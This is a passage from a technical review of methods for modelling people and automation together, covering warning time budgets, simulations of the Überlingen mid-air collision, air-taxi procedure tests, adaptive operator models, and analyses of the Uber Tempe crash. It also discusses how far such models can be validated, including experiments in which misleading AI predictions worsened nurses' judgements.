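There is some evidence that working from needs finds links nobody has drawn. In *Towards a Meta-Model to Specify and Design Human-Agent Teams*, Schneider, Miller and McGuirl (2019) begin with a team's goals and derive roles, then the responsibilities of each role, then the abilities those responsibilities require. Avoiding a collision with terrain, for example, requires someone to understand the terrain, whether or not the aircraft has a display for it. They tried this on a hypothetical reconnaissance flight with unreliable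 satellite navigation, a human pilot, a human sensor operator and three artificial agents. The model had six roles, 23 responsibilities and 27 abilities, and they tested it against scenarios they had written separately.

The analysis identified missing interfaces between an artificial agent and a human, which breaking existing links cannot reveal. But the mission was hypothetical, and Schneider and colleagues do not report how many interfaces were missing or whether an ordinary design review would have revealed them.

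A needs list can also include too much, giving the operator everything that might conceivably help. Bernabei and Patriarca (2025) add a check for this in *Entropy-enhanced EAST to assess distributed situational awareness in human-machine interfaces*. They use entropy, a measure from information theory, to assess whether information is spread among agents in a way that suits the demands of their tasks and their capacity to handle it. An analyst could use this to decide whether the pilot should get the control travel, the minutes left or both.

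The biggest weakness of a needs list is that operators can only ask for information about things they know exist. No airline pilot would have told an interviewer in 2017 that crews needed to know when MCAS was active, because Boeing had left it out of the manual. The analyst therefore needs a second list, in which the engineers who built the machine give its limitations and the decisions each one should change. For an entry such as "relies on one sensor", the analyst would ask what the crew should do when that sensor is wrong, and then what they need to be told.

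Once the missing links have been added to the network, it is worth testing what happens when they break. If the control-travel gauge goes blank, the pilot at least knows that something is wrong, but if it freezes at 60%, the pilot sees a reassuring number and has no reason to doubt it. The broken-links method covers only the blank gauge, and Bolton's message generator, which can alter a message but not remove it, covers only the frozen one, so a thorough analyst would use both. Neither would show whether a pilot who reads a working gauge at minute 8 still has enough time to take over.

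## Time: whether the warning leaves room to act

The time budget runs from the disclosure to the last moment the operator can still act safely, and the timing condition holds if the whole response fits within it. In the altitude-hold flight, a pilot who reads 80% on a working gauge at minute 8 has 4 minutes until the autopilot disconnects. The pilot needs 2 minutes to take over, so there is enough time. A pilot who first looks at the gauge at minute 11 has only 1 minute left, which is not enough.

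### What has to fit into the budget

The response includes more than the pilot's own reactions, because the aircraft also takes time to answer the controls. The 2 minutes in the invented example might divide like this:

| Part | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The pilot turns from the radio to the display | 30 s |
| Understanding | The pilot works out that the autopilot is running out of control travel | 60 s |
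| Deciding | The pilot chooses to fly by hand | 10 s |
| Acting | The pilot disconnects the autopilot and takes the controls | 10 s |
| Response of the aircraft | The aircraft settles under manual control | 10 s |

Better design can shorten some of these parts. A horn might cut noticing to 5 seconds, and the words "take over now" might cut understanding to 10, which would bring the total to 45 seconds. But the last three parts still take 30 seconds, longer than the 20 seconds between disconnection and loss of control, so even the best-designed alarm at minute 12 would come too late.

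### The latest adequate warning

Suppose the takeover must finish before the autopilot disconnects, which keeps the final 20 seconds in reserve. If the control travel in use rises by *r* percentage points a minute and the pilot needs *T* minutes, the latest adequate warning comes when the travel reaches

*trigger (%) = 100 − r × T*

With *r* = 5 and *T* = 2, the trigger is 90%, which the autopilot reaches at minute 10. Without a warning, the pilot responds 100 seconds too late.

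The warning should depend on the minutes left before the autopilot reaches its limit, rather than on a trigger fixed at 90% for every flight. If ice builds up twice as fast, adding 10 points a minute, the autopilot goes from 90% to 100% in one minute, but the pilot still needs two, so the trigger has to move to 80%. In light ice that adds only 2 points a minute, however, a warning at 80% would come 10 minutes before the limit, and the ice might well stop building up before then. The interdependence table showed the need for this same forecast of the minutes left.

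That forecast assumes that the ice will keep building up at its present rate. At minute 9, the autopilot is using 85% of its travel and calculates that 3 minutes are left, so it gives no warning. If the ice then starts to build up twice as fast, the remaining 15% lasts only 1.5 minutes, and even an immediate warning is 30 seconds late. To allow for a doubling at any moment, the designers would have to set the warning at 4 minutes left, which is minute 8 in the original example. Pilots would then get more warnings on flights where the ice was about to stop building up.

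Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which issues warnings based on how soon it estimates two aircraft will collide. *Work Practice Simulation of Complex Human-Automation Systems in Safety Critical Situations* (Clancey, Linde and colleagues, 2013) gives the thresholds used in 2002. About 48 seconds before a predicted collision, TCAS issued a traffic advisory, which tells the crew to look for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds, it issued a resolution advisory, which tells the crew to climb or descend. Two aircraft collided over southern Germany that year even though both advisories came on time.

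### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona hit a Boeing 757 cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels, killing all 71 people aboard the two aircraft. The jets had been at the same height on crossing routes in airspace controlled from Zurich, a conflict that air traffic controllers resolve every day.

In Zurich, one controller was working alone while his colleague rested, an accepted practice on quiet nights. Maintenance had taken the main radar out of use, and the fallback system lacked the optical alert that normally flags converging aircraft. The same work had disconnected the phones, so neighbouring centres could not call to warn him. Then he had to move to a different workstation to handle a late Airbus landing at Friedrichshafen. He spent 25 seconds on a third failed phone call to the airport and another 48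 seconds discussing the options with an assistant.

By the recommended standard, the controller should have acted when the jets were still 20 nautical miles apart. They were less than 10 miles apart when TCAS issued its traffic advisories, and he told the Tupolev to descend only after that. The instruction took him 7 seconds to say, and as he finished, TCAS issued resolution advisories telling the Tupolev to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended, and they collided 36 seconds later.

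This was a communication gap in both directions. TCAS sent the controller nothing, so he could learn of a resolution advisory only if a pilot reported it. TCAS also had no way to receive what the controller had said. The rules gave TCAS priority in a conflict, but a submission to Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, argued that the international procedures said only that pilots "should" follow TCAS, and that Russian rules put the controller first.

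The danger was known before the Überlingen collision. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in 2001 after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. A proposal already existed to let TCAS reverse its instruction if the other aircraft moved the wrong way. Eurocontrol later found that this change would have prevented the Überlingen collision, provided that the cargo crew obeyed the reversal and the Tupolev kept descending. Clancey and colleagues noted that airlines were still installing the new version of TCAS in 2012.

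### Brahms: simulating how people spend their time

The formula for the latest useful warning takes the response time as given. In Zurich, the response time depended on which phone call the controller was making and which desk he was sitting at. Brahms, a simulation system that NASA used to study the accident, calculates response times from a model of the work.

Each person in a Brahms model is an agent with beliefs, which may differ from the facts of the simulated world. Tools such as radars and phones have states, and everything has a location. Rules called workframes start an activity when an agent holds certain beliefs, and thoughtframes derive new beliefs from existing ones. Activities take time, and a higher-priority activity can interrupt another. An agent learns a fact by observing it from the right location or by receiving a message. Clancey (2014) explains in *Simulating Cognitive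 Complexity in Work Systems* that a model of practice has the person move, read the display and infer that there is a problem, whereas a task model might contain the single step "determine the altitude".

The priorities help explain how a competent controller can miss a conflict. In one version of the Zurich model, resolving a conflict has priority 100, answering a pilot who enters the sector 60, handling a landing 40 and monitoring the radar only 5. The simulated controller puts a known conflict ahead of all other tasks, but he may be too busy with those tasks to check the radar and notice a new one.

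The same thing can happen in the altitude-hold example. Suppose a "low margin" lamp lights at minute 8, just as the pilot begins a 3-minute exchange with air traffic control, and the pilot doesn't see it until minute 11. Understanding, deciding, acting and the aircraft's response take another 90 seconds, so the takeover would be complete at 12 minutes 30 seconds, 10 seconds after the aircraft goes out of control. The 4-minute budget seemed ample because the response was expected to take 2 minutes, but that estimate allowed only 30 seconds for the pilot to notice the lamp.

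### How a few seconds decided the outcome

Clancey and colleagues built a general model of this kind of air traffic work, so that they could recreate the accident and also change its conditions. They could vary six things:

- whether one or two controllers were on duty
- whether TCAS was working
- whether the Tupolev's crew followed TCAS
- whether the radar and its optical alert were fully working
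- whether the late Airbus arrived
- whether the phones worked

These give 64 combinations, of which 48 make sense, since a crew cannot follow a TCAS that is switched off. The researchers ran ten test scenarios, as well as one with no controllers and no TCAS to confirm that the aircraft would otherwise collide. Six of the ten are enough to show the pattern:

| Controllers | Other conditions | Outcome |
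|---|---|---|
| Two | Phones out, radar degraded, crew puts the controller first | No collision |
| One | Everything else normal | No collision |
| One | Phones out, crew follows TCAS | No collision |
| One | Phones out, radar degraded, crew follows TCAS | No collision |
| One | Phones out, radar degraded, no TCAS | Collision |
| One | Phones out, radar degraded, crew puts the controller first (as in 2002) | Depends on timing |

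With the phones and radar impaired, either a second controller or a crew that followed TCAS was enough to prevent the collision. But activities vary randomly in length from run to run, so a safe result does not prove that a combination is always safe.

In the last scenario, the same starting conditions led to different outcomes. An early version of the model produced 19 collisions in 100 runs. The researchers then corrected several timings and examined ten runs in which the aircraft were on course to collide.

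| When the controller told the Tupolev to descend | Runs | TCAS instruction to the cargo jet | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the traffic advisory | 3 | Climb | 0 |
| Between the two advisories | 5 | Descend | 2 |
| After the resolution advisory | 2 | Descend | 0 |

When the controller spoke early, the Tupolev was already descending when TCAS selected its instruction, so TCAS instructed the cargo jet to climb. When he spoke late, the Tupolev was still flying level while the cargo jet descended, and they passed more than 600 feet apart. The dangerous period was the roughly 13 seconds between the advisories. An earlier instruction from the controller was therefore not always safer, because its effect depended on the advisory TCAS was about to issue.

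Within that period, the result depended on when the Tupolev's crew switched off the autopilot to begin their descent. The model counted any vertical gap of less than 100 feet as a collision.

| Autopilot switched off | Vertical gap where the paths crossed |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds before the resolution advisory | More than 200 feet |
| In the same second (two runs) | Less than 20 feet; less than 50 feet |
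| 4 seconds after | More than 100 feet |
| 5 seconds after | More than 100 feet |

Part of this result was built into the simulation, because both aircraft were made to follow the descents in the accident report. Any run that matched the real timing therefore had to end in a collision. The researchers were more interested in what had delayed the controller.

The late Airbus was one cause, but the outcome also depended on how long other activities took. In one run, the Airbus crew first called 95 seconds before the traffic advisory, and the controller separated the other two aircraft in time. In another, the crew called 94 seconds before, and the two aircraft collided. To save time, a controller who reviewed the case suggested that after one failed phone call, the controller tell the Airbus crew to contact the airport themselves.

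### Searching the timings systematically

In *Aviation Safety*, Rungta, Brat and colleagues added model checking to Brahms, so that a program steps through the possible durations in turn instead of drawing them at random. Their checker does not store the states it has visited, which saves memory in such a large model.

They wanted to cover every possible run, but each trace took about 15 minutes to generate, and they expected the full set to take weeks. So they used only the shortest, median and longest duration of each activity. About a third of the resulting traces ended in a collision, though, as with the altitude-hold traces, this share is not the probability of an accident.

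The search found an order of events that the ten simulation runs had missed. In those runs, the controller always finished with the Airbus after the resolution advisory. In the actual accident, he finished before the traffic advisory. The checker generated traces with the actual order. He resolved the conflict in some of them, and the aircraft collided in others. Rungta and colleagues concluded that the Airbus made his task harder but was not the only cause.

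The checker tested only three durations per activity. Some activities vary by a few hundred seconds, while the simulated collisions depended on differences of four or five. Different combinations of activities fill some of the gaps, but a dangerous timing could still lie between the tested values. The Überlingen model also treated every change of belief as certain, although Brahms can give a new belief a probability and Rungta and colleagues described how to pass their traces to a probabilistic model checker. They left errors by people and machines for future work.

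### Testing the pace of a system that does not exist yet

Unlike the Überlingen researchers, who had an accident report and a transcript, designers of a new service have only plans and expert opinion. They often discover timing problems when they first put the parts together, when changes are expensive. Work Models that Compute (WMC), a simulation framework, can run such plans earlier. In a test published in 2025, researchers working under a NASA contract used it to examine emergency procedures for air taxis around Dallas.

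WMC describes the work separately from the people and machines that do it. Each action has inputs, outputs, a duration and a rule for when it starts, and the analyst can assign it to a different person or machine without rewriting it. Equations of motion keep the simulated aircraft moving while people discuss what to do, as a real one would.

The scenario had five aircraft, two of them flown remotely. One of these two, Helio, lost the link to its remote pilot and began following a stored plan 20 seconds after detecting the loss. The researchers compared four responses, in which Helio either continued on its route or diverted to another landing site, and the surrounding traffic either changed its routes or just watched for conflicts.

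When Helio diverted and the others responded, an aircraft called Vista needed a new route with a holding pattern. Its pilot, the fleet operator, the airspace service and the landing site all had to agree. By the time they did, Vista had flown further along its old route, and it later had to break off its landing. The plan had been reasonable for Vista's position when the discussion began, but a workable procedure has to start from where the aircraft will be once everyone has agreed. Nobody had yet set a minimum time to allow for this in air taxi traffic.

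The researchers then moved the loss of the link to just before the point where Helio chooses its landing site. Helio turned and began its landing while the remote pilot was still confirming the failure, so it was in the landing site's airspace before the site received any message about the lost link. Another aircraft was already on approach, and the two came too close together. The procedure specified the right message and recipient, but Helio acted faster than the people who had to send the message.

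If Helio waited longer, everyone else would have time to catch up, but it might then act too late. Continuing on the original route caused less replanning, which could help in heavy traffic, but it could also leave an aircraft that nobody could control in the air for longer. Designers can't decide between these risks from the simulation alone, but it gives them a reason to discuss the risks before they write the procedure.

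### Updating the model during operation

An assumed response time that was realistic at the start of a shift may be wrong an hour later. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) proposes keeping a model of the operator running alongside the machine, so that the machine can adapt to the operator's current state.

MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan, execute, knowledge) is a standard control loop for machines that adjust their own behaviour. The software collects data, decides whether something needs to change, chooses a change and carries it out. All four steps use shared models, which the software keeps up to date. These models usually describe the machine and its surroundings, and the teaming version adds the operator's goals, workload and response times. If the operator starts to answer more slowly, for example, the machine can change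 the type and frequency of its alerts.

Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment*, worked this out for search-and-rescue drones. Their software estimates an operator's workload from the number of drones in the air, recent alerts and slow replies:

*workload = 4 × drones + sum of (alert points × 0.7^age) + total response delay*

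An alert is worth 1, 2 or 3 points depending on how critical it is, and its weight falls by 30% with each time step. Suppose an operator has four drones (16 points), a critical alert that has just arrived (3), a medium one from two steps ago (2 × 0.49 = 0.98) and a request that took three steps to answer (3). These add up to a score of 22.98. Above some threshold, such as 60, the drones could stop requesting decisions and report their own instead. The score also affects how long a drone waits for an answer. When a drone detects a possible victim, it requests confirmation from the operator and decides by itself if no reply comes in time.

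The altitude-hold autopilot could use a similar loop to time its warning. If it estimated that a busy pilot now needed 3 minutes instead of 2, it would warn at minute 9, with 85% of the travel in use, instead of at minute 10.

Showing a busy operator fewer alerts could hide the one that matters most. The drone software therefore marks some alerts as essential and always displays them, and a warning about control travel would have to be one of these. The workload score is also only a rough measure of workload, because an operator struggling with a single difficult problem may have few alerts on the screen. Cleland-Huang and colleagues have tried several of their models in simulation or on real drones, but they had not yet validated the workload score in studies with people, and they regard the right thresholds as an open question.

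One of the researchers' crashes shows why the machine's speed matters as well as the operator's. After a low-battery alert, a pilot switched a drone to hover mode to land it immediately. The autopilot responded to the same low battery by starting a return flight, which made the drone climb. The pilot overrode it but had to land from much higher up, and the motors failed on the way down, probably because of the battery. They think the drone would probably have landed safely if the autopilot had not interfered with the first attempt.

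### Are the assumed response times too optimistic?

All these analyses depend on estimates of how quickly people respond, and designers have a motive to assume that people are quick. Boeing, for example, assumed a 3-second response for the 737 MAX. Researchers without that motive can make the same mistake. In the first version of the Überlingen model, phone and radio calls lasted 2 to 4 seconds, while those in the transcript averaged 20 to 30. The simulated controller also noticed the conflict about two minutes before the real one acted. Even after the corrections, the simulated phone calls for the Airbus took less time than the real ones.

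Clancey and colleagues found these errors by comparing the model with records of the accident. The air taxi researchers had no such records. The durations in their model were experts' best guesses, and their simulated people started every action immediately and made no mistakes.

This is a serious objection to any finding that a design leaves enough time, but less so to a finding that the time is too short. If a landing site learns of a lost link too late even when everyone works perfectly, slower people are unlikely to make the procedure work. This reasoning does not always hold. In some runs of the Überlingen case, a later instruction from the controller avoided the collision. Where two parties react to each other, the analyst therefore has to test slow responses as well as fast ones.

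It is also possible to turn the calculation around. Instead of assuming a response time, the analyst can work out the slowest response that each design would tolerate. For the altitude-hold example, with the takeover complete before disconnection, these are the limits:

| Warning at | Ice adds 5 points a minute | Ice adds 10 points a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 min | 30 s |
| 90% | 2 min | 1 min |
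| 80% | 4 min | 2 min |

The designers can then compare these limits with measurements of how long real pilots need. An average is not enough. If half of all pilots need more than 2 minutes, a warning at 90% comes too late for that half even in the slower ice. A warning at 80% would give most pilots enough time in the slower ice, but it would still come too late for the same half in the faster ice.

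## How far the findings of such models can be trusted

Measuring how long pilots take to respond is fairly straightforward, but checking a whole joint model is harder, partly because people expect different things of it. An analyst may claim only that the model can reproduce a past accident, or more boldly that it predicts what operators will do, or most boldly that using it prevents accidents. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support a bolder one.

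### Eight analyses of one crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to monitor it and take over in an emergency. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight methods to the crash, using a preliminary official report and news coverage.

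By their account, Uber's engineers had disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking because false detections could make the ride erratic. The car's software classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a car and finally as a bicycle, but it did not warn the operator. The operator looked up about half a second before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph about 29 feet from the pedestrian. Police alleged that the operator had been watching a television programme on her phone, which she disputed. Her job also required her to look away from the road to check a display and make notes on a tablet.

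| Method | What it shows of the crash | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 39 decisions, actions and events, from missing international standards down to the car | Gradual drift from safe to unsafe practice |
| Bow-Tie | Threats, failed defences and consequences around one hazard, the failure to detect the pedestrian | Interactions between causes; policy and regulation |
| EAST with broken nodes | Tasks, agents and information that performed poorly | One of the six levels from equipment to government |
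| Fault tree | The immediate causes that had to combine | Continuous and simultaneous events |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | 7 of 13 functions outside their normal range | Government and regulators |
| Human Factors Analysis and Classification Scheme | One operator with too many tasks; risky behaviour that Uber had not identified | Government and regulators |
| STAMP-CAST, a relative of STPA for past accidents | Failures of control and feedback at every level | Relationships that are not hierarchical |
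| Sequential Timed Event Plotting | Who did what, and when | Management and regulation |

The software had registered an obstacle but did not warn the operator, who needed to know. The broken-nodes, fault-tree and FRAM analyses all include this communication gap. Stanton and colleagues nevertheless recommended AcciMap, and none of the 21 example recommendations they drew from it is to warn the operator of an obstacle. The examples include leaving the emergency braking on, putting two people in the car and setting standards for interfaces. These measures are sensible, but an investigator could adopt most of them and still leave the operator uninformed.

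The ranking is also weaker evidence than it looks. It rests on expert judgement, according to the RAC Foundation's *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019), which presents the same comparison. One set of criteria came from the work by Jens Rasmussen on which AcciMap is based, so AcciMap's high score on those criteria was perhaps unsurprising, as Stanton and colleagues concede. In their favour, Stanton recommended a different method from the broken-links one he had helped to develop.

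All eight analyses drew on the same early information, and at least one detail in it was doubtful. Stanton and colleagues wrote that the road had no lighting, listed the unlit street as a threat in the Bow-Tie diagram and proposed better lighting as a remedy. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, street lights illuminated the road. Applying another method to the same material would not have exposed the discrepancy.

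### What hindsight adds

The broken-nodes analysis marked 9 of 16 tasks, 5 of 19 agents and 8 of 26 pieces of information as broken, or 22 of 61 nodes in all. Lawless (2022) notes in *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems* that the car was on its second loop of the test route. On the first loop, when nobody was hurt, the same car carried the same operator, with the same duties, past the same small sign telling pedestrians not to cross. Many of the 22 nodes would presumably have looked just as broken then.

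Most models in this field, including Rushby's of the MD-88 and the one Gelman and colleagues built of TAROM flight 381, have passed only this easier kind of test. A test of foresight would give analysts only documents written before an accident, mixed with documents for similar systems that never had one.

Studying designs without a fatal gap shows how often analysts raise false alarms. Suppose 5 of 100 designs contain a fatal gap, and analysts flag 4 of those 5 but also 38 of the other 95. A study of the five accidents alone would show a success rate of 80%, but only 4 of the 42 flagged designs, or about 10%, would contain a fatal gap.

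Hindsight also affects judgements about what an operator could have done. Tempe police concluded that an attentive driver would have avoided the collision. Green argues in *Death By Uber Part 2* that the police used a flawed test of how far ahead the pedestrian was visible, misread the research on reaction times, and wrongly applied data on ordinary drivers to someone supervising a self-driving car. A joint model can contain this last mistake too, since a modeller who takes response times from active drivers will probably make the simulated monitor react too quickly.

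### Do operators behave as the models predict?

In *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses*, Sebok, Wickens and Sargent accept that models of operators need to be realistic and tested against data, and that many existing tools are complex. Human factors engineers developed three such tools with NASA grants and have tested them.

The tools build on the lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. As automation takes over more of the work, routine performance improves, but people cope worse when the automation fails. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey found this pattern in 2014 when they pooled 16 experiments.

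Each tool also includes a model of noticing, which estimates whether and how quickly an operator will see a change. The estimate depends on how conspicuous and how expected the change is, how far it is from where the operator is looking, and how busy the operator is. An earlier paper, *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), compared a model of visual attention with pooled data on pilots who had failed to notice unexpected events.

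| What the tool models | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flight management computers | Five raters used the tool to score three designs | The ranking matched what experts expected |
| A space station's robotic arm | 36 trained people worked at three degrees of automation | Correlation of 0.97 for the response to failures |
| Control of a spacecraft's cabin atmosphere | People worked with and without a decision aid, at higher and lower workload | Correlation of 0.99 for time to detect a fault and 0.88 for time to repair it |

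The first result is the weakest. Three designs can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would match the order the experts expected one time in six. That expected order also does not measure how pilots perform.

The correlations are high, but they appear to rest on averages for only three or four conditions. Assuming normal distributions, unrelated numbers would give a correlation of 0.97 or more about 8% of the time with three points. With four points, the correlation would be 0.88 or more about 6% of the time, and 0.99 or more only 0.5% of the time. The result for detecting faults is therefore the most convincing.

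A correlation also does not show whether the predicted times are right. If people take 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds and the model predicts 5, 10, 15 and 20, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every prediction is half the true time. Designers could use that model to choose the better of two displays but not to set a time budget. In the altitude-hold example, a model that predicted a takeover time of 1 minute instead of 2 would put the latest warning at 95% of control travel instead of 90%, and the pilot would respond a minute too late.

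More data of this kind is hard to collect. In the cabin-atmosphere experiment, the decision aid disappeared without warning at the end, because a failure can completely surprise each participant only once. The developers concede that nobody can fully validate a model that predicts many measures at once, so they recommend testing the measures that matter most to its users.

### A prediction beyond the data

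A model can fit its data well even when its most interesting predictions are about conditions that nobody has observed. In *Predicting the Effects of Automation Reliability Rates on Human-Automation Team Performance*, Hillesheim and Rusnock (2016) modelled a tablet game in which a spaceship appears every 2 seconds and the player draws a route to the planet of the same colour. If the player has not drawn a route within 2 seconds, an automated teammate draws a straight one. The teammate always chooses the right planet but does not avoid collisions, so the player has to redraw some of its routes.

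Thirty-six volunteers each played three games with this teammate. Hillesheim and Rusnock used these 108 games both to set the times and probabilities in their model and to validate it. The simulated and real scores were almost identical (*p* = 0.9965), but a model should reproduce the data used to build it. They then made the simulated teammate send some ships to the wrong planet.

| Teammate's reliability | Average score |
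|---|---|
| 100% | 7,116 |
| 90% | 4,120 |
| 80% | 2,864 |
| 70% | 1,395 |
| 60% | 311 |
| 50% | −1,251 |
| No teammate (real players) | 5,027 |

According to the simulation, a teammate that is right nine times out of ten is worse than none. Hillesheim and Rusnock fitted a straight line to all the simulated scores and put the break-even point at about 92%. Drawing the line only between the 90% and 100% results gives a similar answer:

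*90 + 10 × (5,027 − 4,120) ÷ (7,116 − 4,120) ≈ 93%*

Both figures assume that the player waits for the teammate to make a mistake and then corrects it. Hillesheim and Rusnock acknowledge that a real player who had stopped trusting the teammate might draw more routes before it could act. No volunteer had played with an unreliable teammate, so the break-even point is a hypothesis, which the two researchers had begun to test in an experiment with people.

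### Nurses with good and bad AI predictions

Experiments with people and a working machine can reveal reactions that a modeller did not think to include. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a method called Joint Activity Testing, which measures how people perform with a machine on difficult cases, including some that the machine handles well and some that it handles badly.

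In one study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient. Good performance meant high concern for emergencies and low concern for the rest. Participants worked under four conditions: without AI, with an AI estimate of the percentage likelihood of an emergency, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and with both.

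When the predictions were most correct, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which overrode the highlighted data even when the data did not support it. An explanation beside a misleading number may therefore fail the clarity condition, even though all the information is on the screen.

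These results would probably have surprised an analyst who had assessed the nurses and the AI separately. The AI struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily alone, so the analyst might well have recorded in an interdependence table that the nurses could catch its errors. But in the experiment, the AI's misleading predictions led nurses to mistake emergencies for routine cases and routine cases for emergencies. Follow-up analyses suggested that the nurses could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong, and that they had not simply left the decision to it.

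The exact percentages may not apply to hospital wards. Most of the participants were students, and they rated old cases on a screen, whereas a nurse on a ward can examine the patient or ask a colleague. But the experiment shows that testing each member of a team separately is not enough to predict how the team will perform.

The average effect of an AI's predictions can be misleading. Suppose an AI gives its best kind of prediction in 95% of cases, which improves performance by 60%, and its worst kind in the other 5%, which reduces performance by 108%. The average change is 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 108, a gain of about 52%. A hospital that saw only this average would not know that one case in twenty had become much more dangerous.

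Morey and colleagues say that such tests need considerable expertise and are slow and expensive compared with automated tests of an algorithm. Ten cases are also very few compared with the thousands of traces a computer can generate. The two approaches work best together, because researchers can use the model to find the assumption that matters most and then test it in an experiment. For the altitude-hold example, they could freeze the control-travel gauge at 60% in a simulator and count how many pilots notice.

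### Does joint modelling prevent accidents?

The evidence that modelling people and machines together helps find communication gaps before an emergency is mostly indirect. It includes Philips's estimated savings and the design rules that Stensrud and colleagues derived for drone operators. A direct test would compare accident rates for systems designed with and without a joint model.

When accidents are rare, comparing accident rates with and without joint modelling is almost impossible. Suppose aircraft crash once in a million flights and joint modelling halves that rate. Researchers would need roughly 47 million flights in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The two groups of aircraft would also have to be otherwise alike.

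Field trials are more practical where bad outcomes are common, as in hospitals. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes CONCERN, an AI early-warning system that analyses how often and when nurses check their patients and gives the care team an hourly risk score. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports a year-long trial in 74 clinical units, covering 60,893 hospital encounters, about half of them with the system. The risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN, and patients' stays were 11.2% shorter.

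The trial is strong evidence that a well-designed flow of information between people and a machine can save lives. But it compared wards with and without a warning system, rather than two ways of designing one, so it is not evidence for joint modelling. A similar trial could test joint modelling by comparing the original version of a warning system with one that designers had revised after a joint analysis.

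Such field evidence is scarce even for the systems themselves. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI that can carry out tasks with some independence, found 13 reports that met its criteria, and only two of them evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care. *From model failure to system harm* offers a template for tracing how an AI error in healthcare leads to harm, but reports that nobody has yet validated it on new cases as they occur.

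A system that succeeds in the laboratory may still fail in use. The National Academies committee describes an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Researchers found several causes in the clinics' working conditions, and they could discover these only by going there.

### Would a second analyst find the same gaps?

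If two competent analysts apply the same method to the same system and get very different results, at least one of them has missed something. Stanton and colleagues say that reliability (whether different analysts agree) and validity (whether they find the real causes) are arguably the most important criteria for judging a method. They found little or no information on either for most of the eight methods they compared.

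Built-in lists of categories are expected to improve agreement between analysts. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification Scheme has such a list, whereas AcciMap leaves the choice of actors to the analyst. But a list can limit what analysts look for, so two people may agree because it led them both to overlook the same thing.

Analysts can use their disagreements to estimate how much they have both missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many they catch both times. If one analyst finds *a* gaps, another finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, the estimated total is

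*total = a × b ÷ c*

Suppose two analysts each find 20 gaps, and 10 are on both lists. Together they have found 30, and the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40, so about 10 remain. The formula assumes that the analysts work independently and that every gap is equally easy to find. In practice, both will tend to find the obvious gaps, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. More than 10 gaps therefore probably remain.

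Some omissions come from the method rather than the analyst. Stanton's *Distributed situational awareness (DSA) in sociotechnical systems (STS)* lists wrong information among the open problems for network models. Two analysts using such a model could therefore agree perfectly and still miss a gauge stuck on a wrong reading.

### When the machine no longer matches its model

A model of a machine is easiest to trust when the machine behaves the same way every time. The National Academies committee pointed out that engineers have mostly assumed this consistency when writing requirements for decision aids, and that the assumption fails for AI based on machine learning. Such a system may respond differently to a slightly different input. The committee cites a Tesla that mistook the moon for a traffic light.

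A system can also become less reliable when its surroundings change, a problem researchers call concept drift. An AI system that has learned to recognise targets in images of one region may do badly in another, even though its software is unchanged. Updates, by contrast, change how the machine behaves while its surroundings stay the same.

In the altitude-hold example, suppose an update makes the autopilot disconnect at 90% of control travel instead of 100%. The warning must then come by 80% instead of 90%, because the pilot still needs 2 minutes and the ice still adds 5 points a minute. The old warning at 90% would now reach pilots just as the autopilot disconnects. The earlier proof that they have enough time is valid only for the autopilot as it was before the update.

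An analyst can allow for some variation by modelling a range of behaviour. If a learned autopilot might disconnect anywhere from 85% to 100%, the designers should plan for 85% and warn at 75%, which is minute 7. The result holds for every autopilot within that range. But a wider range means earlier warnings, many of them unnecessary, and if the autopilot might disconnect at any moment, no warning can be early enough.

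Comparing the model with records from actual use also helps. If the autopilot ever disconnects at 82%, the range was wrong, and the analyst should stop relying on the results until someone corrects it. This check works only if the machine records the relevant quantity, and it may reveal the error only after a dangerous flight.

The committee recommended user tests before each software update, particularly if the update affects what the system displays or does. The tests should cover how easily users can anticipate and detect unexpected behaviour. Frequent updates make this testing expensive, and keeping the model up to date adds to the cost. Philips paid $6,000 for his analysis. At that price, repeating it after monthly updates would cost $72,000 a year, or $432,000 if the models were also rebuilt each time.

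### Could a language model do the modelling?

Language models could reduce the effort of modelling by drafting a task model or control structure from manuals, design documents and interviews, and by revising it after each update. A program can check whether the draft follows the rules of a modelling language such as EOFM, but a person who knows the work still has to check whether it describes the real cockpit.

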